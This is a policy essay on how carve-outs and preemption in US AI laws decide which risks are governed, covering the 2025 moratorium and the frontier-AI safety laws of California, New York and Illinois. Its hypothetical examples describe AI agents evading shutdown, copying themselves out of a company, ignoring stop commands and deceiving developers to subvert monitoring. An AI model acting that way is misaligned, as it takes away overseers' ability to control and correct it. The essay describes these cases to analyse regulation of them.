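# How carve-outs in AI laws and executive orders decide which risks are governed

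## How a carve-out leaves a risk without a regulator

A carve-out is a clause that exempts named matters from a rule. Carve-outs matter in American AI policy because most of the country's AI rules come from the states, and since 2025 the White House and some members of Congress have tried to override many of those rules. The law firm Ropes & Gray counts 38 states that adopted AI laws in 2025 alone, with no significant federal legislation to match. Proposals to override state laws usually carve out some subjects, including child safety, leaving state laws on them in force. A risk outside those subjects can end up with no regulator, because the states would lose the power to deal with it and the federal government may never have made a rule of its own.

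Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, as when a fraudster has a chatbot write ten thousand personalised scam emails. Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside the control of its developer or user in a way they cannot readily stop or correct. For example, a company might set an agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) to tidy its servers, and the agent might delete customer records and keep running from a copy on another machine after an engineer shuts down the first. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release, as when an AI company has an unreleased model write code for the next one. Misuse and loss of control can both happen during internal deployment, and a rule that applies only when a product goes on sale will not cover those cases.

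### Three kinds of list

A reserved list names the matters that states may continue to regulate under a clause that otherwise displaces state law. American lawyers also call it a savings clause. According to Ropes & Gray, the legislation that President Trump's December 2025 executive order called for would reserve child safety, data-centre infrastructure and the states' own procurement.

An exclusion takes something out of a law that would otherwise apply to it. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) describes a Portland, Oregon, ordinance that restricts private use of facial recognition in places open to the public, with exceptions for legal compliance, unlocking personal devices and online interaction.

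A law with a coverage list governs only what is on the list. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, give Colorado's 2024 AI Act as an example. It put duties on the makers and users of systems that make "consequential" decisions in fields such as housing, employment, health care and education. Those duties did not apply to a system that made no such decisions, however dangerous it might be in other ways.

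The effect of leaving a risk off a list depends on the type of list. If drafters leave a risk off a reserved list, the states lose their power over it. The law does not apply to a risk left off a coverage list, but it does apply to one left off a list of exclusions. The residual rule covers whatever no list names. Drafters often leave this rule unstated, so readers must infer it from the structure of the clause.

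### How federal law displaces state law

Under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, federal law prevails over conflicting state law, a principle called preemption. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) distinguishes two types. Preemption is express when a federal statute or regulation explicitly displaces state law. It is implied when a court infers it from the structure and purpose of the federal law. A court may do so because federal regulation fills a field, such as nuclear safety, so completely that it leaves no room for state law, because nobody could obey both laws at once, or because the state law obstructs Congress's aims. An executive order cannot preempt state law on its own. As Ropes & Gray points out, companies must keep obeying a state's AI law until a court strikes it down.

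When a clause expressly displaces state "requirements", the Supreme Court normally takes that to include common-law duties, which come from judges rather than legislatures, such as the duty of care in negligence. But in a case about boat safety, it held that a clause displacing "a law or regulation" did not bar common-law claims. An AI bill that displaces "requirements" could therefore take away an injured person's right to sue, while one that displaces "a law or regulation" probably would not.

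A reserved list also does not fully protect the state laws on it. In *Geier v. American Honda*, a car safety case, the Supreme Court held, partly because of a savings clause, that the statute's express preemption clause did not displace claims against the manufacturer. It then held that federal law displaced the same claims by implication.

Under floor preemption, federal law sets a minimum and states may demand more. The Center for Progressive Reform's *CPR Scholar Authors Discuss Their New Books on Federal Preemption* gives the example of the Clean Air Act, under which California and Connecticut have stricter air-quality standards than the federal ones. Under ceiling preemption, states may not demand more than federal law does. Ceilings have been far less common, according to Buzbee (2009). Drafters often create one by forbidding state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the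 federal ones. The Supreme Court held that a clause of this sort displaced California's slaughterhouse rules, even though slaughterhouses could have obeyed both the state and federal rules.

Buzbee (2007) argued in *Asymmetrical Regulation* that mistakes in a federal ceiling are harder to correct than mistakes in a federal floor. States and courts can add to a floor that turns out to be too low. A ceiling, which Buzbee preferred to call a "unitary federal choice", puts the whole decision in one institution at one time, and if its information goes out of date, nobody else may act on better information. Advocates of free markets reply that this restriction is intended, since a manufacturer can plan around a single known rule. That reply is somewhat persuasive where a federal rule exists and somebody keeps it current, but much less so where there is no federal rule.

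In *Null Preemption*, Nash (2010) named the situation in which the federal government displaces state law and puts nothing in its place. In the 2000s, for example, the Environmental Protection Agency refused to let states limit greenhouse gas emissions from cars, while arguing that it had no power to set limits itself and would not set them even if it did. Nash thought such cases had been uncommon but were likely to multiply, and was especially wary of agencies that create them by the "back door". In *Nothing is Real*, Glicksman argues that courts should not infer preemption where the federal body has no jurisdiction over the activity.

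Leaving a regulatory gap can be sensible policy. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 barred state laws on airlines' "rates, routes, or services" and cut back federal regulation of the same things, because Congress had concluded that competition would serve passengers better. *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) stresses that the law was narrow, since states kept their rules on damaged luggage, airport zoning and pilots' licences. Bullock found no precedent for preempting state law across a whole technology with so little federal regulation in its place, which is roughly what the House of Representatives approved for AI in May 2025. Fu and Phillips-Robins, who studied technologies from nuclear power to genetically modified food, likewise found that Congress usually supplies a federal rule when it displaces state ones and rarely displaces state law across an entire policy area.

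Commentators disagree about whether the Constitution allows Congress to block state laws without putting a federal scheme in their place. In *Murphy v. NCAA*, a 2018 case about sports betting, the Supreme Court held that Congress may not command state legislatures, and that preemption has to rest on a federal law regulating private actors. Fu and Phillips-Robins take this to mean that Congress must create some federal scheme before it can bar the states from a field. Riggs disagrees in *Moratoria After Murphy*, arguing that a statute giving companies a right to be free of certain state laws already regulates private actors, and that the Court has never struck down an express preemption clause because the federal scheme behind it was too weak. Riggs still thinks that broad preemption without a federal standard would be a bad idea. Riggs's constitutional argument seems stronger, but the practical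 difference may be small, because even on the stricter reading a thin scheme that dealt with a few of the many risks might be enough.

### How courts read a list

When a law lists exceptions, judges decide what an omission from the list means partly by using canons of construction, which are presumptions about language. The Congressional Research Service's *Canons of Construction* (2025) states one of them as "the expression of one thing implies the exclusion of others". If a preemption clause reserves child safety and elections to the states, a court that applied this canon would infer that Congress meant to reserve nothing else.

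The Supreme Court (2013) reasoned similarly in *Hillman v. Maretta*, a preemption case about federal employees' life insurance. The statute allowed payment to someone other than the named beneficiary only if the right documents had reached the government before the employee died. The Court refused to read that narrow exception as general permission for state law to redirect the money.

Drafters who foresee the problem can add a general phrase at the end of the list, such as "or other serious harm". Under another canon, however, courts read the general phrase in light of the items before it. In *Fischer v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court gave the example of a zoo sign that tells visitors not to pet, feed, yell or throw objects at the animals, "or otherwise disturb them". Someone who eats lunch in front of a hungry gorilla may well disturb it, but has not broken the rule, because the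 named acts all involve direct harassment. The Court applied this reasoning, by six votes to three, in the case of a man charged with obstruction after entering the Capitol on January 6, 2021. It held that the statute's general words covered only interference with evidence and other things used in an official proceeding.

An older case that the majority cited, *Begay v. United States*, comes closer to the AI problem. A sentencing law listed burglary, arson, extortion and crimes involving explosives, and then added conduct that "otherwise" posed a serious risk of injury. Drunk driving can certainly pose such a risk. The Court left it out all the same, because the listed crimes were purposeful and violent. (It later struck down the general phrase altogether as too vague.)

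An imaginary AI law might cover "biological weapons, cyberattacks and other catastrophic harms". Following the reasoning in *Begay*, a company could argue that the named harms all involve a malicious person, so the closing phrase covers other kinds of misuse but not loss of control, which can happen without anyone intending harm. A regulator would answer that the common feature is the number of victims. Both readings are defensible. *The Association Game* (Ziemnick, 2025) notes that finding the common theme is hard when reading a law this way, and that some scholars think the method lets judges bring in their own policy preferences.

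The canons are presumptions that a statute's context can rebut. States can also appeal to a separate presumption that Congress does not displace their traditional powers over health and safety unless it clearly intends to. But the Supreme Court has applied this presumption inconsistently, and in 2016 it suggested that the presumption does not apply when a statute contains an express preemption clause. Lower courts have disagreed since. A legislator who wants states to keep their power over loss of control would do better to name that risk in the statute.

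### The gap as a formula

The set of ungoverned risks, U, can then be written as a subtraction:

**U = P − R − F − G**

P is the set of risks in the preempted field, before any exceptions. R is the set of risks on the reserved list, F is the set that federal rules cover, and G is the set that laws of general applicability reach. Those laws, such as negligence or fraud law, apply to everyone and do not single out AI. The risks in P that are not in R, F or G have no regulator.

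This is the smallest the gap could be, because two of the subtractions may assume too much coverage. A reserved list permits states to act but doesn't require them to, so residents of a state that never passes a law remain uncovered. The reach of general law is also uncertain, and Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, reports very little agreement among experts on what "generally applicable" means in AI bills. California's SB 53 would probably not count, because it puts duties specifically on AI developers. Tennessee's ELVIS Act might count, because it protects musicians against imitation of their voices by any technology, but the state plainly passed it because of AI. General law also tends to apply late. Fu and Phillips-Robins observe that courts usually find liability for discrimination only after it has happened, and that a victim will find it harder to sue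 a software supplier than the employer who used the software.

An imaginary statute, Act A, reads, "No state may enforce a law regulating AI systems, except a law on child safety or elections." An alternative, Act B, reverses the drafting and says, "No state may enforce a law on hiring software or faked political videos. All other state laws stand." Under both acts, a federal rule requires developers to test each model, before public release, for its usefulness in making biological weapons and in breaking into computer networks. Fraud law and employment-discrimination law also survive under both, and no other general law applies. The table sets out ten risks under each act.

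| Risk | Who can deal with it under Act A | Who can deal with it under Act B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI-made sexual images of children | States | States |
| 2. Chatbots that encourage self-harm in minors | States | States |
| 3. Faked videos of election candidates | States | Nobody |
| 4. Scam calls in a cloned voice | Courts, under fraud law | States; courts, under fraud law |
| 5. Hiring software that rejects older applicants | Courts, under discrimination law | Courts, under discrimination law |
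| 6. A novice who makes a pathogen with a model's help | Federal government | Federal government and states |
| 7. A gang that uses a model to break into hospital networks | Federal government | Federal government and states |
| 8. Theft of a model from a developer with poor security | Nobody | States |
| 9. An agent on public sale that its user cannot stop | Nobody | States |
| 10. An unreleased model that copies itself out of the company | Nobody | States |

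Under Act A, P contains all ten risks. The reserved list removes risks 1, 2 and 3, the federal rule removes 6 and 7, and general law removes 4 and 5. That leaves 8, 9 and 10. Two of these involve loss of control, and one of those happens during internal deployment, which a test before public release may not cover. If negligence law also survived, it might let someone injured by the runaway agent sue, but it would not require anyone to test the agent beforehand.

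Act A leaves this gap because it displaces state law on all of AI, while the federal rule covers only two dangers. If it displaced state law only on the subjects the federal rule covers, no risk would lose its regulator, even if the list of powers reserved to the states were short. Bullock therefore advises matching the scope of preemption to the scope of federal policy. For instance, a federal bill with whistleblower protections and transparency duties for frontier developers could displace only state laws on those two subjects. Railway law works in a similar way. State safety rules give way to federal regulations "covering" the same subject, and the Supreme Court has held that a federal regulation must substantially subsume the subject to displace them. Federal speed limits for trains met that test. A federal floor also avoids the gap, because it displaces only state rules weaker than the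 federal one.

Act B reduces the number of risks without a regulator from three to one. It displaces state law on risks 3 and 5, but discrimination law still covers risk 5, so only risk 3, faked videos, has no regulator. States can now act on stolen models and runaway agents, although nothing requires them to.

Suppose that two years later an eleventh risk appears, a fault that spreads from one company's agents to another's through the messages they exchange. Nobody had it in mind when either statute passed, so neither lists it. Under Act A, it falls within "AI systems" and outside every exception, so states may not regulate it, and it stays ungoverned until Congress or a federal agency acts. Under Act B, any state may legislate immediately. Each statute lists only two items, and the difference comes entirely from the residual rule.

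The case for a residual rule like Act A's is that under Act B a new risk could lead to fifty different state laws. Fu and Phillips-Robins think the argument for a single federal rule is strongest for the development of the largest models, where the market is national and the fixed costs are very high. But that argument supports having a federal rule, and Act A has none for the eleventh risk. Under Act A, legislators also have to decide who should handle dangers that nobody has yet described. Bullock compares this to asking someone five or ten years after the invention of electricity to divide its regulation between Washington and the states.

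Reversed drafting can also go wrong, because an item on the list of displaced laws can be too broad. Bullock discusses a proposal by the policy writer Dean Ball that takes roughly this form. It would create federal transparency duties and, in exchange, displace state laws on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure mandates and "mental health". Bullock approves of the structure but finds the last category much too broad, since it would displace many harmless or useful laws besides those on AI therapy that Ball seems to have had in mind. Ball's proposal has a three-year time limit, so any mistake in the list would be temporary. Bullock suspects that three years may be too long for AI and suggests two.

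## The 2025 moratorium on state AI laws

In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's main tax and spending bill. Its backers rewrote the ban several times over the next seven weeks, adding and dropping exceptions as they looked for votes. The Senate removed the ban from the bill on 1 July.

### The House text

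The ban began as section 43201(c) of the bill. The first version, printed in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Subtitle C—Communications* (2025), would have barred state and local governments from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or "automated decision systems" for ten years. The definitions were broad. An AI system was any software, hardware or tool that used AI "in whole or in part", and a statistical formula that scored job applicants could count as an automated decision system.

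The exceptions depended on what a state law did, and none named a subject such as child safety. States could keep laws whose "primary purpose and effect" was to remove legal obstacles to AI or to speed up permits and procurement for it. They could apply a generally applicable law to AI if they treated comparable non-AI systems the same way. They could also charge reasonable fees that covered their costs.

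The full House passed a slightly different text, which AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025) reproduces. It covered state laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI that had "entered into interstate commerce", and added an exception for any provision whose violation "carries a criminal penalty". *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel, 2025) shows how that exception could have protected only part of a statute. A Virginia statute made it a crime to use deepfakes for fraud or defamation and gave victims a right to sue. The state could have kept the criminal provision but might have lost the right to sue.

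The drafters joined the other exceptions with "and", so on a literal reading a state law had to satisfy all of them. An ordinary consumer-protection statute would not have qualified, because its main purpose is not to help AI spread. Supporters of the ban read the exceptions more broadly. One said in the R Street Institute's *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws* that states could still use their existing laws on deceptive practices, civil rights and defective products.

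Forty state attorneys general from both parties opposed the ban. According to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, they warned that it would nullify laws on AI-generated explicit material, deceptive deepfakes, rent-setting algorithms and automated phone scams.

### The Senate text and the broadband money

The Senate was considering the bill under reconciliation, a procedure that lets a bill pass with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. Every provision in such a bill must affect the budget, and the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, assesses whether it does. A plain ban on state laws seemed likely to fail this test, so on 5 June Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, attached the ban to a federal programme that pays states to extend broadband access. He also added $500 million to the programme.

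Cruz's draft, reprinted in full in TCAI's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025), kept the House's operative words but applied them to any "eligible entity" under the broadband programme, in practice the states. It relaxed the exception for general law by dropping the equal-treatment condition and giving "a body of common law" as an example, and it removed the exception for criminal penalties. Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, warned that this removal could have blocked a Utah law extending the definition of child sexual abuse material to AI-generated images.

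By the time the parliamentarian approved a revised draft in June, Cruz's moratorium had become a "temporary pause" (Axios, 2025). The amount of money at stake was still disputed. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, pointed to a clause that let the Commerce Department take back broadband grants from states that broke the ban. The clause covered the $42.45 billion already committed as well as the new $500 million, so a state that accepted a small share of the new money and later broke the ban by accident could have lost all its broadband grants. They also thought companies could probably sue states directly, because courts have allowed such suits under the similarly worded Airline Deregulation Act.

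After the parliamentarian reopened the question, Cruz's side revised the text again. Under the new version, a state would put its older grants at risk only if it took some of the new money. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text*, Cruz's office called the programme "optional" and said it would not affect a state's "tech-neutral" laws.

### The Blackburn-Cruz compromise

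Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, had objections concerning the ELVIS Act, her state's law against imitating musicians' voices, which she wanted to protect, and the Kids Online Safety Act, a federal bill she sponsored that had not passed. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed on a new draft that cut the ban to five years and listed examples of the general laws that states could keep. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* quotes the list, which named laws on unfair or deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material and "rights of publicity", meaning a person's control over the use of their name, voice and image.

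Under a condition that followed the list, a state law was exempt only if it did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems in order to "reasonably effectuate the broader underlying purposes of the law". In a second commentary, *The AI Moratorium*, Arnold and Bullock (2025) argued that this condition would probably nullify the exceptions. The ELVIS Act, for example, almost exclusively targets AI systems and their outputs, so nearly all of its burden falls on AI companies. A court might have applied the condition only to common law, the last item on the list, but the comma before the condition suggests that it applied to every item. Common law is also general by nature and unlikely to burden AI disproportionately, so the condition would have had little effect if it applied only there.

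R Street's commentator rejected this reading and expected the opposite problem, that states would stretch the exception for general laws to regulate AI under another name. Tennessee could also have argued that a burden is disproportionate only if it exceeds what a law's purpose requires, and that a law against cloned voices has to burden the software that clones them. That argument might have succeeded, but the state would have had to make it in court, probably against a company with much more money to spend on the case. The same would have been true of every child-safety law on the list.

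The groups the exceptions were meant to satisfy rejected them. On 30 June, a Coalition of over 130 organizations (2025), including several musicians' and songwriters' groups, wrote to Senate leaders that many of these laws "burden AI systems by design". Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, complained that the language "was developed without our input", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*.

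Blackburn abandoned the deal that evening. *Changes made to AI moratorium amid bill's 'vote-a-rama'* (Gross, 2025) reports that she called the language "unacceptable" and complained that it gave states less room to protect children than the Kids Online Safety Act would. She then joined Senators Maria Cantwell and Susan Collins in sponsoring an amendment to remove the whole provision. The Senate approved the amendment 99 to 1 at about 4:30 a.m. on 1 July, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025).

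Opposition to preemption was weaker than the vote margin suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove the ban (Communications Daily, *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline*, 2025) and later promised to bring it back. Alvarez, who opposed the ban, blames its defeat on poor drafting and the awkward changes needed to fit it into reconciliation, and does not think nearly every senator objected to the idea. President Trump returned to preemption in an executive order that December.

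### What the drafts would have done to a law on catastrophic risk

In June 2025, while senators were rewriting the ban, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a bill about the most capable AI models. It would require their developers to write safety plans and report major incidents to the state. WXXI News' *NY lawmakers want to avoid 'critical harm' by AI* (2025) includes among these incidents a model acting without a user prompting it, so the bill dealt directly with loss of control.

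None of the exceptions would have covered the RAISE Act. A duty to write a safety plan is a "documentation" requirement, which the drafts expressly barred. The bill placed duties only on AI developers, so it was not a law of general applicability. It was to be enforced through civil liability, so the House's exception for criminal penalties would not have applied. Haykel likewise concluded that both the House and Senate texts would curb the RAISE Act and laws like SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic risk that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

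The table compares its position with that of two laws on subjects the compromise named. "At risk" means a court could reasonably have ruled either way.

| Draft | Utah's law on AI-made sexual images of children | Tennessee's ELVIS Act | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| House committee, ten years | At risk | At risk | Blocked |
| House as passed, ten years | Safe where it carries criminal penalties | At risk | Blocked |
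| Senate, 5 June, ten years | At risk | At risk | Blocked |
| Senate, late June, ten years | At risk if Utah took the new money | At risk if Tennessee took the new money | Blocked if New York took the new money |
| Blackburn-Cruz, five years | Named, but subject to the burden test | Named, but subject to the burden test | Blocked if New York took the new money |

Haykel found a similar pattern when he reviewed sixteen state laws. He judged that the ban would likely void six, all of which put duties directly on the makers or users of AI. He was less sure about eight others, including the ELVIS Act and all three of the children's laws he examined, which mostly concerned social media feeds and personal data. Blackburn was therefore bargaining over laws that a court might have spared anyway, while a law on catastrophic risk clearly fell within the ban.

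The House moratorium would also have blocked a much weaker state law. The policy analyst Adam Thierer, who seems to have originated the idea of a moratorium in 2024, had suggested that states could still require transparency. Tech Policy Press' *House Moratorium on State AI Laws is Overbroad, Unproductive, and Likely Unconstitutional* pointed out that the House text ruled that out by barring documentation requirements.

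No draft of the moratorium created a federal safety rule in exchange for blocking state laws. The House version came with $500 million for the Commerce Department's computer systems, and the Senate version came with broadband grants. This was null preemption. Representative Jay Obernolte, one of the ban's main supporters in the House, had advised against it in February, when he told a technology conference, "We can't preempt something with nothing." Under the supporters' reading, negligence law would have survived, but it would not have required any developer to write a safety plan or report an incident to New York.

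### The patchwork argument

Supporters argued mainly that companies could not cope with fifty sets of rules, since a developer that sells one model nationwide would have to follow every state's law at once. A pause would prevent fragmentation and give Congress time to write a national framework, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center (2025). R Street's commentator referred to "over 1,000 AI-related laws" and warned that state rules would make it harder for American firms to compete with China. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that a patchwork "would probably be a real mess".

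The figure of 1,000 overstates the problem, because it seems to be a count of proposed bills, most of which never pass. The advocacy group Public Citizen estimated that the ban would displace a little over 200 laws. Opponents also questioned whether those laws conflicted. When Obsolete's reporter asked supporters of the moratorium for examples of state AI rules that a company could not obey at the same time, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian think tank, replied that state bills used 57 different definitions of AI, but he gave no example of two contradictory rules. Colorado requires companies to keep some hiring data and California lets people have their data deleted, but California's law exempts data that another law requires a company to keep.

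Checking fifty-seven definitions would still cost money, especially for a small company without many lawyers. Haykel, who opposed the ban, accepted that a single federal standard could help start-ups for this reason. Frontier models also raise national security questions, which strengthens the case for regulating them under a single rule. At a conference covered in IAPP's *How proposed AI enforcement moratorium cuts into US state-level powers*, one speaker said that a patchwork of state rules on frontier AI "would also be really damaging".

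But the ban's final form would not have made state laws uniform. The coalition of 130 groups predicted that states with existing AI laws and healthy budgets would turn the money down. New York and Montana were due to receive similar amounts from the broadband programme, but the money equalled 0.3 percent of New York's state budget and 22 percent of Montana's. New York could have refused its share of the new funds and enforced the RAISE Act, while Montana would have found it much harder to refuse. The ban would then have restrained mostly the states least likely to regulate frontier developers, while the states its supporters complained about most kept their laws.

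The argument that state laws would hurt American companies in competition with China is weaker. As Obsolete noted, China regulates AI more strictly than the United States does, and its companies had still narrowed the gap with American ones. This suggests that a country can regulate AI and remain competitive. It doesn't prove that regulation has no downsides, and companies may find one strict national system easier to follow than fifty lenient ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had some sympathy for simpler rules but called the ban "far too blunt an instrument", because it would leave the country with neither state action nor a national policy.

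### Who won an exception

Children's safety and musicians' rights won exceptions, at least on paper. Both had well-organised groups behind them, but organisation alone was not enough. The International Longshore and Warehouse Union, which represents over 40,000 workers, objected that the compromise would stop states from protecting workers against automation. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety objected in defence of state rules for self-driving vehicles. The compromise named neither subject. Children and musicians also had the support of Blackburn, whose vote mattered because four Republicans voting with every Democrat could remove the ban. An exception here seems to have required the support of a senator whose vote the sponsors needed, though one negotiation is thin evidence for a general rule.

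Catastrophic risk also had organised advocates. Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Future of Life Institute, which all work on AI safety, signed the coalition's letter of 30 June. The letter concentrated on children, artists and consumers, never mentioned catastrophic risk, and asked the Senate to remove the whole ban. In *Congress might block state AI laws for a decade*, Nathan Calvin of Encode said he would welcome a strong federal safety law that displaced state ones, but objected that the moratorium took away "all leverage" over AI companies. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene cited loss of control as a reason to reject the provision, writing that she would not vote for "the development of skynet and the rise of the machines". None of these statements asked for an exception for catastrophic risk.

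That was probably sensible, because an exception could have made the ban easier to pass, and the advocates had allies who might help them defeat it completely. The ban's supporters would also have had good reason to refuse an exception. TechNet, a trade group whose members include OpenAI, Google and Meta, had asked the White House for a moratorium on state laws "related specifically to the development of frontier AI models". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had asked for a federal law displacing state restrictions on model development. The sponsors could exempt child safety and musicians' voices and still give these companies what they had requested, but exempting catastrophic risk would have removed much of what the industry wanted from the ban.

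## How California, New York and Illinois define catastrophic risk

After the Senate dropped the moratorium, three states enacted laws of the kind it would have blocked. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act or replace its entire text with California's. The compromise that followed put Californian wording into much of the bill, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). LegiPlex (2026) dates the amendments to 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 passed the state House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the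 first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models.

The California, New York and Illinois laws each impose duties on developers of frontier models, and nearly all of those duties concern catastrophic risk.

### The definition

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contain the same definition of catastrophic risk, almost word for word. It is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a very large harm. The harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. It must also come from a single incident in which the model does one of these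 things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- commits a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

Deaths and serious injuries count together, so 51 serious injuries are enough to meet the threshold. Property includes intangible property, but a fall in a company's share price does not count. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues note in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2026) that the threshold is consistent with the most severe tier in China's plan for natural disasters.

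The item on weapons covers a narrow range of misuse. If a model helped someone build an ordinary bomb that killed 60 people, the definition would not apply, because conventional explosives are not on the list.

The item on cyberattacks and crimes covers less misuse than it seems to. A gang that directs a model step by step through an attack on a hospital network is arguably giving it human oversight, which would put the attack outside the item regardless of the number of deaths. California's attorney general could respond that the act requires courts to construe it liberally and that its findings list "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" as a danger. The attorney general would have a better case against a gang that only picked the target and left the agents to carry out the attack. As agents need less direction, the item will probably cover more misuse.

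Accidents are a larger gap. An AI agent running a chemical plant could misread a sensor and release a gas that kills 60 people, without anyone making a weapon or attacking a computer. Murder normally requires intent or something close to it, and the agent would have been doing the job its operator gave it. SB 53's findings refer to "malfunctions" as well as malicious uses, but loss of control is the only malfunction clearly on the list.

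The item on evading control applies even if no one commits a crime or acts maliciously. Because it expressly names loss of control, a company could not use the reasoning in *Begay* to escape it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), which compares six state bills with international and industry frameworks, found that all six bills cover weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes, and that most, but not all, also cover loss of control. The three acts do not define "evading", so a court would have to decide whether an agent that ignores a stop command for ten minutes has evaded control.

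The list also has no closing phrase such as "or other serious harm", so a court would have little basis for adding a fourth item.

### What the laws exclude

The definition has three express exclusions. One is for information that the public could already find, in much the same form, without using a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). Few courts would be likely to apply this exclusion to a model that finds the right papers on making a pathogen, explains them and works out why an experiment failed, because no paper provides that help. A developer could still argue that the exclusion applies, since most of what a novice needs to make a pathogen is somewhere in published papers.

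The exclusion for "lawful activity of the federal government" would cover, for example, the armed forces' use of a model. California's act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. The remaining exclusion covers harm caused by a model in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This exclusion adds little because the definition already requires a material contribution.

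The laws' size thresholds exclude far more. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed this figure and analysts project about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

Every developer of such a model must publish basic facts about it at release, report critical safety incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. Only a "large" developer, with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, must also publish a safety framework and summaries of its risk assessments. The civil penalties for breaking these rules also apply only to large developers. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors but little revenue could therefore train a frontier model, fail to report a fatal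 incident and owe no penalty under those provisions. New York also exempts academic research at accredited universities in the state.

### Critical safety incidents

Developers must report four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs), or their theft or alteration, if death or bodily injury results
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
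- loss of control that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring

Loss of control counts as an incident if it injures even one person, far fewer than 50. But if an agent escaped its developer's control and destroyed $900 million of customer records without hurting anyone, that item would not apply. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model's weights, the theft would not count as an incident until somebody was hurt.

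Deception is the only item that requires no actual harm. It counts only if the model deceives its developer, so lying to a customer does not qualify. The deception must also happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", which the developer is usually the first to judge.

For example, a developer might set up a fake server to see whether a model will delete the record of its mistakes. If it does, the developer does not have to report it. The exception does not cover the same behavior during real work for the company's engineers or in a test of the model's programming ability.

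The exception has a sensible purpose, since a duty to report each positive result might discourage developers from testing for deception. But developers are most likely to catch a model deceiving them in a deliberate test, because successful deception in ordinary work may go unnoticed. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model, so some of these results should reach the public eventually.

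All three laws require a report to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, but their other terms differ more.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal reporting deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a reasonable belief that an incident occurred | 72 hours after a reasonable belief that an incident occurred |
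| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Independent audits | Optional | Optional | Yearly from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protections in the act | Yes | No | Yes |

These deadlines are useful only if the state can find out when a developer misses one. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticizes California's law because the state will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Illinois's auditors should help, since they can see unredacted documents and are not allowed to have a financial interest in the developer. But the audit and framework duties begin a year after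 the rest of the act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

### Models used inside the company

The definition of catastrophic risk covers a developer's own "development, storage, use" of a model, so it applies before the model goes on sale. A large developer's framework must explain how the company decides whether to use a model extensively in-house and how it secures unreleased weights. The framework must also cover the risk that a model used internally will circumvent oversight. Every three months, the developer must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. These duties cover the unreleased model that copies itself out of the company, a case that nobody could deal with under the imaginary Act A.

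The acts leave developers to decide which tests to run and how much risk is too much. A large developer must follow its own framework or face a penalty, but it can limit its obligations under the framework by promising little. California also lets developers choose a different reasonable schedule for the summaries, while New York and Illinois require the state to agree to it.

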